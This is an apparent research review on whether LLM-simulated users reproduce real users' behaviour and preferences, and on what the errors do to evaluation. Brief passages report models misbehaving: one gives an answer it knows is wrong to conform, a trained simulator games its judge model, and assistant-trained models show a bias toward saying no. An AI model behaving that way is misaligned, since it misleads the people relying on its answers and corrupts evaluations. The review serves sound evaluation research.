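In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much an assistant's score depends on the user it is tested with. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent for an online shop handles customer requests such as exchanging a keyboard or cancelling an order. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gives the customer all the information the task requires.

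Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o, the agent in every run, succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its success rates with two other customer models fell in between. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the public tasks during its training, but the agent's score still rose by nine points without any change to the agent.

The researchers chose 18 of the tasks for the comparison with people. GPT-4o had tried each task five times, with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer. The researchers used the number of successes, from zero to five, to set six levels of difficulty and took three tasks from each level. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each, with about 40 people in most groups.

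On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated customers. The way the researchers picked the tasks guaranteed the 50.0% figure. The 67.0–75.9% range comes from the full set of tasks, so it shouldn't be compared with the 45.2%.

A gap of five points looks small, but an average can hide larger errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculated the gap at each level of difficulty and averaged the gaps without regard to direction:

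calibration error = sum over levels of w × |h − s|

Here h is the agent's success rate with people at that level, s is its success rate with simulated customers, and w is the share of people's attempts at that level. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with Americans 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21 points. Over all six levels, the error for Americans was 15.1 points.

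| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall success rate almost equalled the simulated 50.0%, but the calibration error was 11.7 points. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had a lower success rate, and the simulation was less accurate for them. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The researchers kept only White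 speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so they can't tell how much of the difference is due to dialect. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

Part of the calibration error comes from the method. An agent that would succeed at a task 20% of the time in the long run has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% level. Even a second batch of identical simulated customers would then show a higher success rate than the one recorded. This inflates the error for every group, but it doesn't explain the larger error for speakers of African American Vernacular English, because the researchers compared all groups with the same simulated results.

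The failures had different causes too. In samples of 45 failed conversations, the researchers blamed only the customer in 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. A developer who looked only at the simulations would focus on the agent's mistakes and neglect its handling of muddled requests.

Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic helped for some groups and backfired for others. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as people. Telling them to use fewer reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving simulated customers an Indian name and home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but giving them a Kenyan name and home city raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. A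 default tone learned from simulated applicants could likewise suit some groups much better than others, and an overall satisfaction score wouldn't show the difference.

### Reacting to disagreement

The shop's customers were following instructions, so they had no opinions of their own to defend. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Huang gave a model each conversation up to that point and asked it to write the user's next message. Another model then judged whether the user pushed back in each real and simulated message, for example by disputing what the assistant had said.

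| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Most of these simulated users objected more than people did, so simulated users aren't always too agreeable. Luna, the main simulator, pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed with the user. The other models came closer to the difference people showed between these two situations, even though Opus pushed back about twice as often as people did. A simulator can therefore resemble people in what makes it object without matching how often they object.

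Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model labeled wrong, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it failed.

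If an assistant praises a budget that doesn't add up, a real applicant may be pleased, while a simulated one like Luna may well point out the mistake. A model would infer from the simulated conversations that applicants dislike false praise, even though the objection came from Luna's knowledge of budgets.

The size of Luna's shortfall is uncertain. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, and about half of these seem to have really been a way of insisting. Counting that half as pushback would shrink the shortfall from about 12 points to between 5 and 8. Language models also did all the labelling, and one alternative judge found almost no shortfall in a sample of 100 conversations.

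Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but didn't make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to rely only on knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, made its replies to agreement and disagreement differ realistically. It still disputed most of the challenges that the judge considered wrong.

### Reacting to confidence

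Real users also respond strongly to how sure an assistant sounds. In the Rel-A.I. experiment, people relied on 87% of confident answers, 54% of moderately confident ones and 9% of unsure ones, averaged over five subjects. Users simulated by the best model Wang and Hu tested relied on 43%, 33% and 11%. Their reliance fell as the answers became less confident, as it did for real users, but by 32 points instead of 77. A developer using these simulations would greatly underestimate how much an assistant's tone affects whether people check its answers.

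Describing different kinds of users to the models, such as people who often check answers, didn't reliably reduce their errors. It lowered one model's average error in reliance from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but raised its error in reproducing the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

### Customers who don't leave

Real users can leave a conversation when they have had enough. Most experiments can't study this well because the researchers pay participants to finish a task. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used records of conversations that people were free to leave. A Chinese matchmaking service had an AI sales agent talk to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended with a payment.

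Chen took 374 of these conversations and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, Claude wrote the parent's next message, based on the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting the sale) to 4 (deciding to buy).

The simulated messages were on average only 0.09 steps too keen for parents who eventually paid, but 0.40 steps too keen for those who didn't. Non-buyers resisted the sale in 25.1% of real messages but 13.5% of simulated ones, and considered buying in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The error was especially large after a sales pitch, when parents considered buying in 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones, so a sales agent trained on such customers would learn to pitch too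 often.

Chen then told the simulated parents that they could be uninterested, curt or impatient. This removed nearly all the overall bias, but their messages were now 0.10 steps too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 steps too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That is too harsh, because even a perfect simulation could produce this pattern. Imagine ten parents who have had identical conversations so far. Five will now write "busy" and leave, and five will ask the price and eventually buy. A simulation based only on the conversation should write "busy" half the time. On average, its replies will then seem too keen for the parents who left and too reluctant for those who bought. The instructed simulation got the overall level of interest about right. It didn't predict which parents would leave, but the conversation and profile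 may not have contained the information needed to do so.

One sentence of instructions might therefore help a developer choose a default for all applicants, but it would help much less with guessing when a particular applicant has had enough.

### Training models to be users

Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It is very small by current standards but simulated users much better than GPT-4o did.

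| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Kept to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% |
| Recognised where users stopped (score out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Average likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% |

The detector gave real users' messages a score of 90.2%. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming problems when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. It may be, but no real people did the same tasks, so we can't tell which score is closer to the one GPT-4o would get with real users. UserLM also often added requirements of its own, such as a name for a function. Real users do this too, but anyone who drew preferences from these conversations would collect demands that no person had made.

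In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pass for a particular person. A judge model received the person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, one real and one generated. The generated message earned a higher reward the more it seemed to the judge to be the real one. The researchers capped the reward because early versions had learned to write messages that seemed more human to the judge than the real ones. In a later test, 360 human judges picked the model's chat message over the real one 57% of the time.

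Simulated conversations can seem realistic one at a time but still differ from real ones as a collection. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 real support chats from a telecoms company. Sixteen volunteers rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones. Yet a program trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones was right 97.7% of the time, so the simulated ones must have shared patterns that the volunteers missed or didn't mind.

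### Does sounding human bring the preferences closer?

Training made UserLM and the support-chat models behave more realistically, but neither study measured whether the simulated users expressed the same preferences as the people they imitated. Wang and colleagues compared the content of simulated messages with what each person had written, and one version of their model scored 4.7 out of 100 for similarity on chats. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, since a person could reasonably say many different things next. But the same training method produced messages that people mistook for the real ones more than half the time, so a convincing message is poor evidence that the person would have said anything like it.

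Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, found that models trained to imitate people's comments, reviews and messages copied their tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion. Their alternative, HumanLM, learns to infer the beliefs, goals, emotions, values and stance behind a reply before writing it. During training, a judge model checks these guesses against what the person wrote.

Across six collections of real replies, HumanLM scored on average 16.3% higher for agreement with people than the best alternative for each collection. That gain is relative, and HumanLM still averaged only 13.2 out of 100. On chats with AI assistants, the most relevant collection here, the score rose from 5.8 to 6.1. In a separate test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated replies. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time,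 compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. They also said HumanLM's reply was more likely to match their stance and main reasons, so training on states of mind seems to bring simulated opinions somewhat closer to real ones.

Dou and colleagues report the most favourable result. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine AI assistants on a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant out of 10. GPT-4o simulated the same people, and a model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. When GPT-4o had only basic information about the user, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Detailed profiles raised it to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of using people.

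Describing a person's writing style in the profile had little effect on its own. For maths, the best profile covered how the person interacted, including how much they wrote, when they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. For documents, it also helped to include what the person knew and wanted. Simulated users can get group preferences right even when they sound obviously artificial, as the ones simulated by GPT-4o did in *PRISM-X*.

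Each of these correlations compares 27 group averages, one for every combination of assistant and difficulty level or type of document. These averages don't show how much individual users varied. Two people who worked on the same document topic with the same assistant gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time.

GPT-4o had also extracted the profiles, including people's preferences about tone and formality, from the same conversations it then simulated. That is reasonable for testing new assistants on familiar users and tasks. But a developer who already had an applicant's conversation about one draft would want to know what the applicant will prefer for the next, and the experiment didn't test whether a profile from one conversation applies to another.

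## Do simulated users repeat people's first answers, their reconsidered answers, or neither?

People fix some of their inconsistencies when they see them. A simulated user that differs from real people because it never had those inconsistencies might therefore be closer to what they would want on reflection than their own first answers are.

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of hasty and inconsistent judgements, so simulated users might repeat people's first answers, biases included. Developers also train models to reason consistently, which could bring simulated answers closer to reconsidered ones. Training might also add biases that people don't have, and then simulated answers would match neither people's first answers nor their reconsidered ones.

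Bias experiments can help distinguish these three possibilities. Suppose real applicants' acceptance rate for a set of comments is 16 percentage points higher when a developer calls the comments "honest" than when the developer calls them "harsh". If simulated applicants repeat people's first answers, they should also show a gap of about 16 points. If their answers are closer to people's reconsidered ones, the gap should shrink towards zero. A gap of 50 points, or one in the opposite direction, would suggest a distortion introduced by the model.

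Many of these experiments test a model without assigning it a persona. They reveal tendencies that a simulated user might share, but experiments with personas are more direct evidence of how simulated users answer.

### Crowds that know too much

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) describes an early test in which OpenAI's models played the participants in classic experiments. In the ultimatum game, a large model accepted nearly all offers of half the money or more and rejected most offers of a tenth or less, much as people do. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people (65%) kept giving what they believed were electric shocks until the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants.

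The simulated participants did not reproduce people's errors on factual questions, even though the results above look like human behaviour. When people estimate how many bones an adult has, their guesses vary widely. On each question of this kind, at least half of the participants simulated with ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer. Aher and colleagues called this hyper-accuracy distortion and found more of it in the more advanced models.

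The problem persists. Huang looked at 20 conversations in which GPT-6 Luna, playing a user, objected after the assistant endorsed that user's belief. In 10 of them, Luna corrected that user's belief, whereas none of the real users corrected their own.

A developer can't learn what real applicants misunderstand from simulated applicants who all understand it correctly, even though that extra knowledge might seem to bring the simulation closer to what people would say on reflection.

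### Biases larger than people's

On other tests, models show the same biases as people, only stronger. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares how the opinions of simulated survey respondents and real people shifted in response to news stories that framed crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus in a particular way.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder asked models to emulate people's moral decisions or advise on them. In one test, based on everyday conflicts from Reddit, they asked about the same choice in opposite ways, such as whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate or to stay in it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how much the wording mattered.

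In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models problems like the one about a disease that threatens 600 people. The models, answering as themselves, chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described as either gains or losses.

| What changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| News framing of a policy issue | 0.10 standard deviations | 0.64 (Qwen) and 0.45 (Gemma) |
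| Asking about an action or its opposite | 4.6 points | 9.8–33.7 points |
| Describing outcomes as gains or losses | 19 points | 27–79 points |

The 19-point figure comes from students who had read little or nothing about the options. It is rough because the students always saw the gain problems first, and those problems covered different topics from the loss problems, so order and topic may have contributed. But four of the six models showed gaps larger than even the 50 points in the original disease experiment. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of models' answers choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%, though there is no human figure to compare with that result.

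The news experiment is the most relevant because its models simulated people. A news story can contain a good argument, so changing one's mind after reading it isn't necessarily a bias, but the simulated respondents greatly overreacted. They got the relative sizes of the effects roughly right, with a correlation of 0.85 for Qwen. More elaborate personas reduced Qwen's average effect to 0.39–0.48 standard deviations, which was still several times too large. A developer might learn from simulated applicants which change of wording matters most, but not how much it matters.

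#### A habit of saying no

Some of the models' biases in moral choices aren't exaggerated human ones. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before. The models also had a general tendency to answer "no". A simulated applicant with this habit might say "no" to both "Should I soften these comments?" and "Should I leave them as they are?", so a developer who asked only one would mistake the habit for a preference.

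The biases towards inaction and towards answering "no" seem to come from training models to be assistants. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly, while neither appeared in the version without chat training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that a developer could avoid some distortions by choosing a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant.

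Other distortions are even less like what a person would do. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### Acting out a famous experiment

When a model shows a well-known human bias, it may be repeating accounts of the experiment from its training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by running classic experiments with and without naming them, using both the original material and invented equivalents.

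In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of three lines matches another after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and they go along with the group about 37% of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but conformed 83.3% of the time when it mentioned Asch. It sometimes stated the correct answer, then deliberately gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt mentioned Asch, until Bose told them to be warm and cooperative. The larger one then conformed 46.2% of the time with Asch's lines but only 3.8% with invented symbols, which is consistent with it recalling the original experiment.

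Anchoring followed a different pattern. When an anchor is raised from low to high, people's estimates typically rise by about half the difference. The estimates from gpt-oss-120B didn't change at all for facts it could recall, but rose by almost the full difference for invented quantities. Relying on the anchor may be sensible when it is the only information available, but it is still a worry for questions about bluntness on a scale from 1 to 10, where there is no fact to recall.

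Reproducing a textbook bias is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user would share people's biases in an ordinary conversation. When the model simulates an applicant asking for comments on a draft, it may have no famous experiment to copy.

Models also copy behaviour they have just read about. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Without any text to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times as much weight as gains. After it read a research summary that put the human figure at 1.96, its own figure rose to 1.79, even though the summary presented loss aversion as a bias. After it read a summary that put the human figure at 1.07, its own was 1.04. However, the prompt told the model to use only the information provided, so copying the reported behaviour may have been a reasonable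 response to the task.

Another of their experiments produced an error that is harder to excuse. They told GPT-4o and Qwen that two currencies had equal value and that people preferred, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so this doesn't show a preference for Tenits. But GPT-4o inferred one every time, and both models favoured Tenits in their own choices. A model could similarly infer that an applicant prefers gentle comments when they chose 12 gentle comments over 11 blunt ones because they wanted more comments.

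### Caring about privacy, and acting on it

People's behavior around privacy often differs from what they say about it, so privacy is a useful test of whether simulated users reproduce what people say or what they do. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with the results of 15 human studies. The models averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better, and giving GPT-5 more time to reason didn't help.

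In one of the human studies, people disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which of their answers would be published. In some simulations, the same control made simulated people disclose less. These simulations failed to reproduce people's first answers, and they don't seem to match what people would say on reflection either. Someone who thought it through might decide that control makes disclosure safer, or that it makes no difference, but it's hard to see why control would lead them to disclose less.

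High scores on the behaviour tests also need care. Li and colleagues divided how often the simulated people did something in one condition by how often they did it in the other. If this ratio, r, is above 1, the effect is in the right direction and the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

up to a maximum of 100. The formula leaves out the size of the effect in people. To score 95, simulated people must do something about 63 times as often in one condition as in the other, so a simulation that wildly exaggerates an effect scores better than one that gets its size right.

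The researchers also told GPT-5 and three other models to weigh costs and benefits as busy people do. One simulated person had answered 5 out of 5 when asked whether they were extremely motivated to take all the steps needed to keep their data safe. After the instruction, they answered 3, saying that they balanced security with convenience. On average, the instruction improved the match with people's behaviour by about 3 points and worsened the match with their stated attitudes by about 2.

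Real respondents tend to give the more idealistic answer, so the simulated answer of 3 matches theirs less closely. But it may be closer to what they would say after someone reminded them that they use the same password everywhere. A simulation could therefore be less accurate about first answers and more accurate about reflective ones. To test this, researchers would have to remind real respondents of their habits and ask them again.

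### Would a more consistent simulation be closer to reflection?

There is a reasonable case that simulated users would give people's reconsidered answers. When people reconsider, they readily fix circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and often fix answers that changed only because the same option was described differently. A model can apply the same rules without human fatigue or the human motive to seem tougher than one is. It could also leave out the random errors in people's first answers.

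Some larger and newer models are more consistent. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), 45 models gave biased answers in 17.8–57.3% of situations, and larger models tended to be less biased. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99.2% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and 2.6% when it was lower. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, took it 82.9% and 53.6% of the time, respectively.

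Always picking the option with the higher expected value breaks none of the rules that the Cornell students reconsidered. But the students didn't clearly move towards that policy, since their average attitude to risk stayed much the same. A cautious person can also be consistent, so a model that always follows expected value may be consistent without matching that person's preferences.

People also stand by many of their inconsistencies. Suppose someone gives two conflicting answers, choosing "gentle" in one situation and "blunt" in another that seems equivalent. If people resolve a share r of such conflicts by settling on one option, a simulation that repeats their first answers will match this share of their reconsidered answers:

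1 − r/2

It gets both answers right when people keep the conflict and one of the two right when they resolve it. A simulation that always gives consistent answers, and always knows which option people would settle on, will match

1/2 + r/2

The Cornell students revised 46% of their conflicting pairs. If each revision settled on one option, a simulation that repeated their first answers would match 77% of their reconsidered answers across all the conflicting pairs. A perfectly consistent simulation would match 73% if it always picked the option they settled on, but only 50% if it picked at random. Consistency matches better than repeating first answers only if people resolve more than half of their conflicts and the simulation predicts which option they will settle on.

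#### More information and more time

Two of the experiments come somewhat closer to testing reflection. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four information cards about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four cards. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 79 to 32, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66.

The improvements may have little to do with reflection. Most of the cards gave reasons to choose the safe option, which the models already chose 83–100% of the time when they read about gains. The cards could therefore increase safe choices much more when the models read about losses, which would shrink the gap even if the wording mattered as much as before. Students who opened two or more cards showed no clear framing effect, but they chose how many to read, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

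Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o about several related bets together instead of one at a time. What the model had read about people's behaviour then affected its answer only for the bet whose possible gain and loss were equal, where copying people didn't lower its expected winnings. Seeing related choices together can therefore make a model less likely to copy people, but the experiment doesn't show that its answers came closer to those of people who also considered the bets together.

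Asking a model to reason first can also change the preference it expresses. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-4 chose a larger, later payment over a smaller, earlier one 16% of the time when it answered directly and 34.5% of the time when it reasoned step by step. The ranking of languages by patience also changed with the method, resembling people's preference reversals.

### Letting a model say "it depends"

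A simulated user may seem to have a firm preference only because the researcher allowed no other answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They then gave the models 3,000 concrete dilemmas and compared the models' stated rankings with those implied by their choices.

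When the models had to pick a side every time, the match between their answers to abstract questions and their choices varied greatly. The researchers then let them answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the ranking used only comparisons on which the model took a side without being forced to.

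When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to about zero or below. Some models chose a neutral answer almost every time, which left too few decisions for a meaningful ranking. The same models could therefore look principled or incoherent depending on the answer options. Putting a model's own stated ranking in its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and often made the match worse.

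These were the models' own values, not those of people they were simulating, but simulated applicants could have the same problem. If they can answer only "gentle" or "blunt", a developer can't distinguish a firm preference from a forced guess. Some real applicants would say it depends on the deadline, and a simulation that always picks one of the two answers would hide this. For a fair comparison, real and simulated applicants would need the same options.

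### When the treatment changes the person

Developers often use simulated users to compare two versions of an assistant. They use the same persona with both versions and assume that any difference in ratings comes from the assistant. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this assumption can fail because a short persona leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model simulating the user fills in the rest from whatever it reads next.

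In an example from Lin and colleagues, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, the model may play someone less active. Two different people then rate the two coaches, even though the persona hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

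User drift can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose half of all applicants are confident and half are nervous. Confident applicants rate blunt comments 8 out of 10 and nervous ones rate them 4, while both groups rate gentle comments 7. In a real experiment, blunt comments would average 6 and gentle ones 7. But in the text that models learn from, people who receive blunt comments have often asked for them. If reading blunt comments makes the model play a confident applicant 80% of the time, the average for blunt comments becomes

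0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2

Blunt comments now beat gentle ones, although no applicant's opinion has changed.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things that the treatment couldn't have changed. For instance, a developer could ask simulated applicants whether they had ever won a grant before. If 60% say yes after blunt comments and 30% after gentle ones, the comments have changed the applicants' past. The researchers measure such differences by adding up the gaps for each possible answer and halving the total:

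½ × (|0.6 − 0.3| + |0.4 − 0.7|) = 0.3

Lin and colleagues had simulated users either answer a political survey question after a leading statement or talk to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. They then asked the simulated users about facts such as citizenship and race, as well as political views. For most models, the answers differed between the two conditions. Small differences can arise by chance. A leading statement might also change how real people describe their politics, but it shouldn't change their race. With films, the answers of the two smallest and oldest models differed very little, perhaps because these models are worse at inferring what sort of person would be in the conversation. Better models may therefore be more prone to this inconsistency.

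Adding details to the persona, and keeping them the same in both conditions, often reduced the drift. Adding answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it, but adding region, income, education and marital status made it worse at first for several models in the survey. For applicants, adding a sentence about how they reacted to their last harsh review would probably help more than adding their income.

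User drift may also help explain why simulated framing effects are so large. A model given an alarming story about crime might start to simulate someone who already worried about crime, and this change of person would add to any effect of the story itself.

None of these experiments showed simulated users their own conflicting answers and compared their revisions with real people's. Drift would also complicate that test. If a researcher tells a simulated applicant, "You asked for gentle comments, but last week you called kind comments useless," the model may start simulating someone who secretly wants blunt ones. The researcher could then mistake a switch to a different imagined applicant for a change of mind.

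## What happens to the errors when simulated conversations are condensed into a prompt?

Suppose real applicants want comments with an average bluntness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, while simulated applicants average 52. Suppose also that a single simulated conversation typically lands 20 points above or below that 52. The 8-point gap is a bias that all the conversations share, and the 20 points are scatter. If a developer averages n conversations, the typical error is

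√(bias² + scatter²/n)

| Simulated conversations | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 |

The first 100 conversations remove most of the error, and the next 900 remove about a fifth of a point. A distilled prompt isn't literally an average, but if every simulated applicant leans too far towards gentleness, nothing in the transcripts will show it.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much averaging a model's answers reduces error. The study asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions, and each model answered each question about 350 times. For a typical model, the error common to all its answers to a question made up about 91% of the variance, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the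 answers had been unbiased on each question.

The same figures show how many independent answers a group is worth. If a share ρ of the variance is common to all n answers, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.906, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The exact number won't carry over to preferences, since most of these models were small and the right answers ranged from tiny fractions to very large numbers. But simulated people tend to agree with themselves more than real people do, so averaging has little scatter to remove.

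### One model in every role

In self-play, a single model may play both the applicant and the assistant, then write the summary. If training has biased the model towards gentle comments, it writes them as the assistant, gives thanks for them as the applicant, and records in the summary that applicants like them. A developer reading the transcripts sees the same preference many times, though every instance may come from that one bias.

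The difference this makes can be enormous. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that "gentle" and "blunt" are equally likely to be what most applicants want, and that a simulated applicant points to the right one 70% of the time. Ten simulated applicants all say "gentle". If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of "gentle" are

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

If all ten answers repeat one judgement, the odds are still only 7 to 3.

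Using different models for different roles has limited benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other, so agreement between two good models may be weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. Fortuna and Bertalanič got a 6.6% improvement from mixing five models of similar accuracy, but no mixture clearly beat the best single model.

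Having the models discuss their answers didn't help much either. After three rounds in which models saw each other's estimates and revised their own, the spread within a group fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed.

These studies could detect shared mistakes because their questions had known answers. For applicants' preferences, the only answer key is what real applicants say.

### A rule that fits nobody

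Condensing the conversations can also add errors of its own, even if every simulated applicant is a perfect copy of a real one. Here is what three applicants ask for:

| | Tone | Length | Suggested rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant: "Go easy on me, keep it short, and leave my sentences alone." | Gentle | Short | No |
| Second applicant: "Be kind, but cover everything and show me better wording." | Gentle | Long | Yes |
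| Third applicant: "Don't soften it. Just the main problems, with fixes." | Blunt | Short | Yes |
| What most of them want | Gentle | Short | Yes |

A model asked to summarise the patterns could reasonably write "Give short, gentle comments and suggest rewrites." Each part of this rule matches what two of the three applicants want, but none of them wants all of it. The first applicant would get rewrites they asked not to have, the second too little detail, and the third comments that are too soft. Adding more applicants with the same three sets of wishes would only make the rule look better supported.

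The conditions on a preference can also easily be lost. Suppose someone wants blunt comments on code and gentle ones on poems, and eight of their ten conversations are about code and two are about poems. The summary "prefers blunt feedback" is right for the conversations about code but wrong for the two about poems, where bluntness could hurt most. Changing it to "prefers balanced feedback" would make it wrong for all ten, even though it sounds safer.

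Models condense heavily. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), summaries were about 48% as long as a short conversation but only about 3% as long as a very long one, and asking for a "very detailed" summary made hardly any difference. Repeated rewriting makes this worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a "brevity bias", in which methods that repeatedly refine a prompt drift towards short, generic instructions. It also describes a sudden loss of detail when a model rewrites everything it has accumulated.

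A preference can even disappear because of its position in the text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks a line about a user's favourite skincare brand in a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session. The line was 40% of the way through the summary after session 8 and 93% of the way through by session 30. Over the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit and the system cut text from the end, including that line. By session 50, the only mention of skincare concerned the user's niece.

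#### Minorities, strength and doubt

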